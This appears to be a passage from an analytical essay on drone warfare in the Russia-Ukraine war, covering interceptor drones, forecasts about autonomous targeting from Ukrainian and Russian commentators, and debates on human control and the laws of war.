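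Interceptor drones are cheaper than missiles, and Ukraine was already flying them in May 2026. But if each one needs a person to fly it, the defender becomes the side short of pilots. If an interception takes ten minutes and a raid passes within an hour, one pilot can stop at most six drones, so stopping 163 would take at least 28 pilots. Autonomous targeting is easier to justify in air defence than on a supply road, because the target has nobody on board and few civilian aircraft fly through a region during a raid. The software must still not mistake a helicopter or an airliner for a drone. Air defence may therefore be the first area where armies let software choose targets on a large scale.

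A defender can also attack the source of the raids. Sergei Poletaev, co-founder of the Russian analytical project Vatfor, has said that the best air defence is "tanks on the enemy's airfield", and that Russia should eliminate the force that strikes its territory. But crews can launch many long-range drones from a road or a field, so tanks would have to take and hold a very large area. Kramnik called in November for Russia to give priority to industry in Siberia and the Far East, which would help by placing more factories farther from Ukrainian launch sites.

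### Forecasts of the next stage

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, made the clearest official forecast that autonomy will follow mass use. In June 2026 he told the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN that the next step was cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them. dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026) reports that he expected drones that select their own targets to change the course of war soon. An army with many drones and few soldiers would want this combination of low cost and autonomous targeting. Fedorov was responsible for such an army, and for attracting money and engineers to it. By 23 July, Russian media were calling him the former minister.

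Poletaev disputes how much drones can do, and only indirectly how they choose targets. In Говорит Москва's *Аналитик спрогнозировал наделение беспилотников наступательными функциями* (2026), he said on 31 August that a drone was "small-calibre artillery" that replaces the machine gun, the mortar and the anti-tank missile. He called this a revolution because a guided weapon can do things a shell cannot, but said it was confined to one part of land warfare. A drone cannot yet storm a position, and he thinks that is still several years away.

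His objection weakens the idea that a war of autonomous drones would need no infantry. A drone that chooses which trucks to attack can cut a supply road, but soldiers still have to occupy the village at the end of the road. The war up to 2025 fits this view. Meduza found in June of that year that drones had not made rapid advances possible. Cheap drones that find and attack targets on their own could even make advances harder for both sides, because any movement would be more dangerous.

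Andrei Kortunov, a Russian political scientist at the Valdai Club, drew a political conclusion from the same limits. He said in July that many in Kyiv were hoping for a miracle and believed Fedorov could provide it. In Теляшев's *Эксперт: на Украине есть иллюзия, что все можно решить за счет дронов* (2026), he called it an illusion that drones could solve every problem at the front and end the war on terms Ukraine could accept. He did not address whether autonomous drones would be more effective than the present ones.

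Pukhov and Baluyevsky, who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to stay secondary for a long time, accept that drones have revolutionised war. If cheap parts and better networks were enough to cause this revolution, armies could keep adding drones without letting them choose targets. A Russian essay published in translation by the newsletter Russia Analyzed also describes a "drone revolution" but gives AI a larger future role. It predicts that smaller and cheaper components, networks and AI-based systems will lead to war between "unimaginably large swarms" of drones of many types and sizes. The two forecasts are compatible if AI mainly coordinates the swarm and people still choose what it attacks.

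The specialists RT interviewed in September expect artificial intelligence to spread sooner, with drones that use it becoming common in the Russian army in the near future. That forecast is imprecise, because drones that only follow a target the pilot has marked also count as using artificial intelligence.

Chadaev disagrees with Fedorov more directly than any of these do. He said that communications, not drones, would be the main weapon by 2030. Every drone needs navigation and data for making decisions, so the side that can keep data flowing will have the advantage, regardless of drone numbers. If he is right, armies will spend on protecting the link, and autonomy will remain a fallback for when it breaks. His company is best known for a fibre-optic drone, so he has a commercial interest in links that survive jamming. But his argument also applies to swarms, because drones that cannot exchange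 data may all attack the same truck.

It is also uncertain which side autonomy would favour. In 2024, Re: Russia compared drone warfare to the arrival of the Maxim machine gun and argued that drones with artificial intelligence could permanently deprive Russia of its advantages in manpower and weapons. Labour-saving software would help Ukraine's smaller army in this way only if Russia did not have it and could not copy it. If Beskrestnov is right that Russia now leads, the larger army also has the better software.

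### Human control and the law

Kramnik's July interview does not discuss human control, mistaken targets, civilians or legal limits. Kuzyakin had taken up the subject in Izvestia on 23 June. His article, *IPO на крови* ("An IPO on Blood"), accuses a former head of Google of testing "banned" artificial intelligence for killing people in areas near the front (Кузякин, 2026). The title suggests a commercial motive, which is to raise a company's value through combat use before it sells shares.

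No treaty in force that June prohibited autonomous weapons as a class, so "banned" is wrong if it refers to a general treaty. Russia was one of three states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons in December 2024. The laws of war do require attackers to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, whatever weapon they use. That requirement covers the fully autonomous drone that, according to Bondar's CSIS report, Russia had probably already used in combat.

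Writers on the other side nevertheless share Kuzyakin's concern about machines that kill people. Kirichenko warns of the ethical problem of machines making life-and-death decisions, and considers people essential for the final judgment as well as for logistics. Fedorov describes cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them, and mentions no person at the moment of the strike. If his ministry meant to keep a person there, that would depend on rules about who may launch such a drone, where and against which targets, and on whether an operator with five drones and half a minute has time to refuse.
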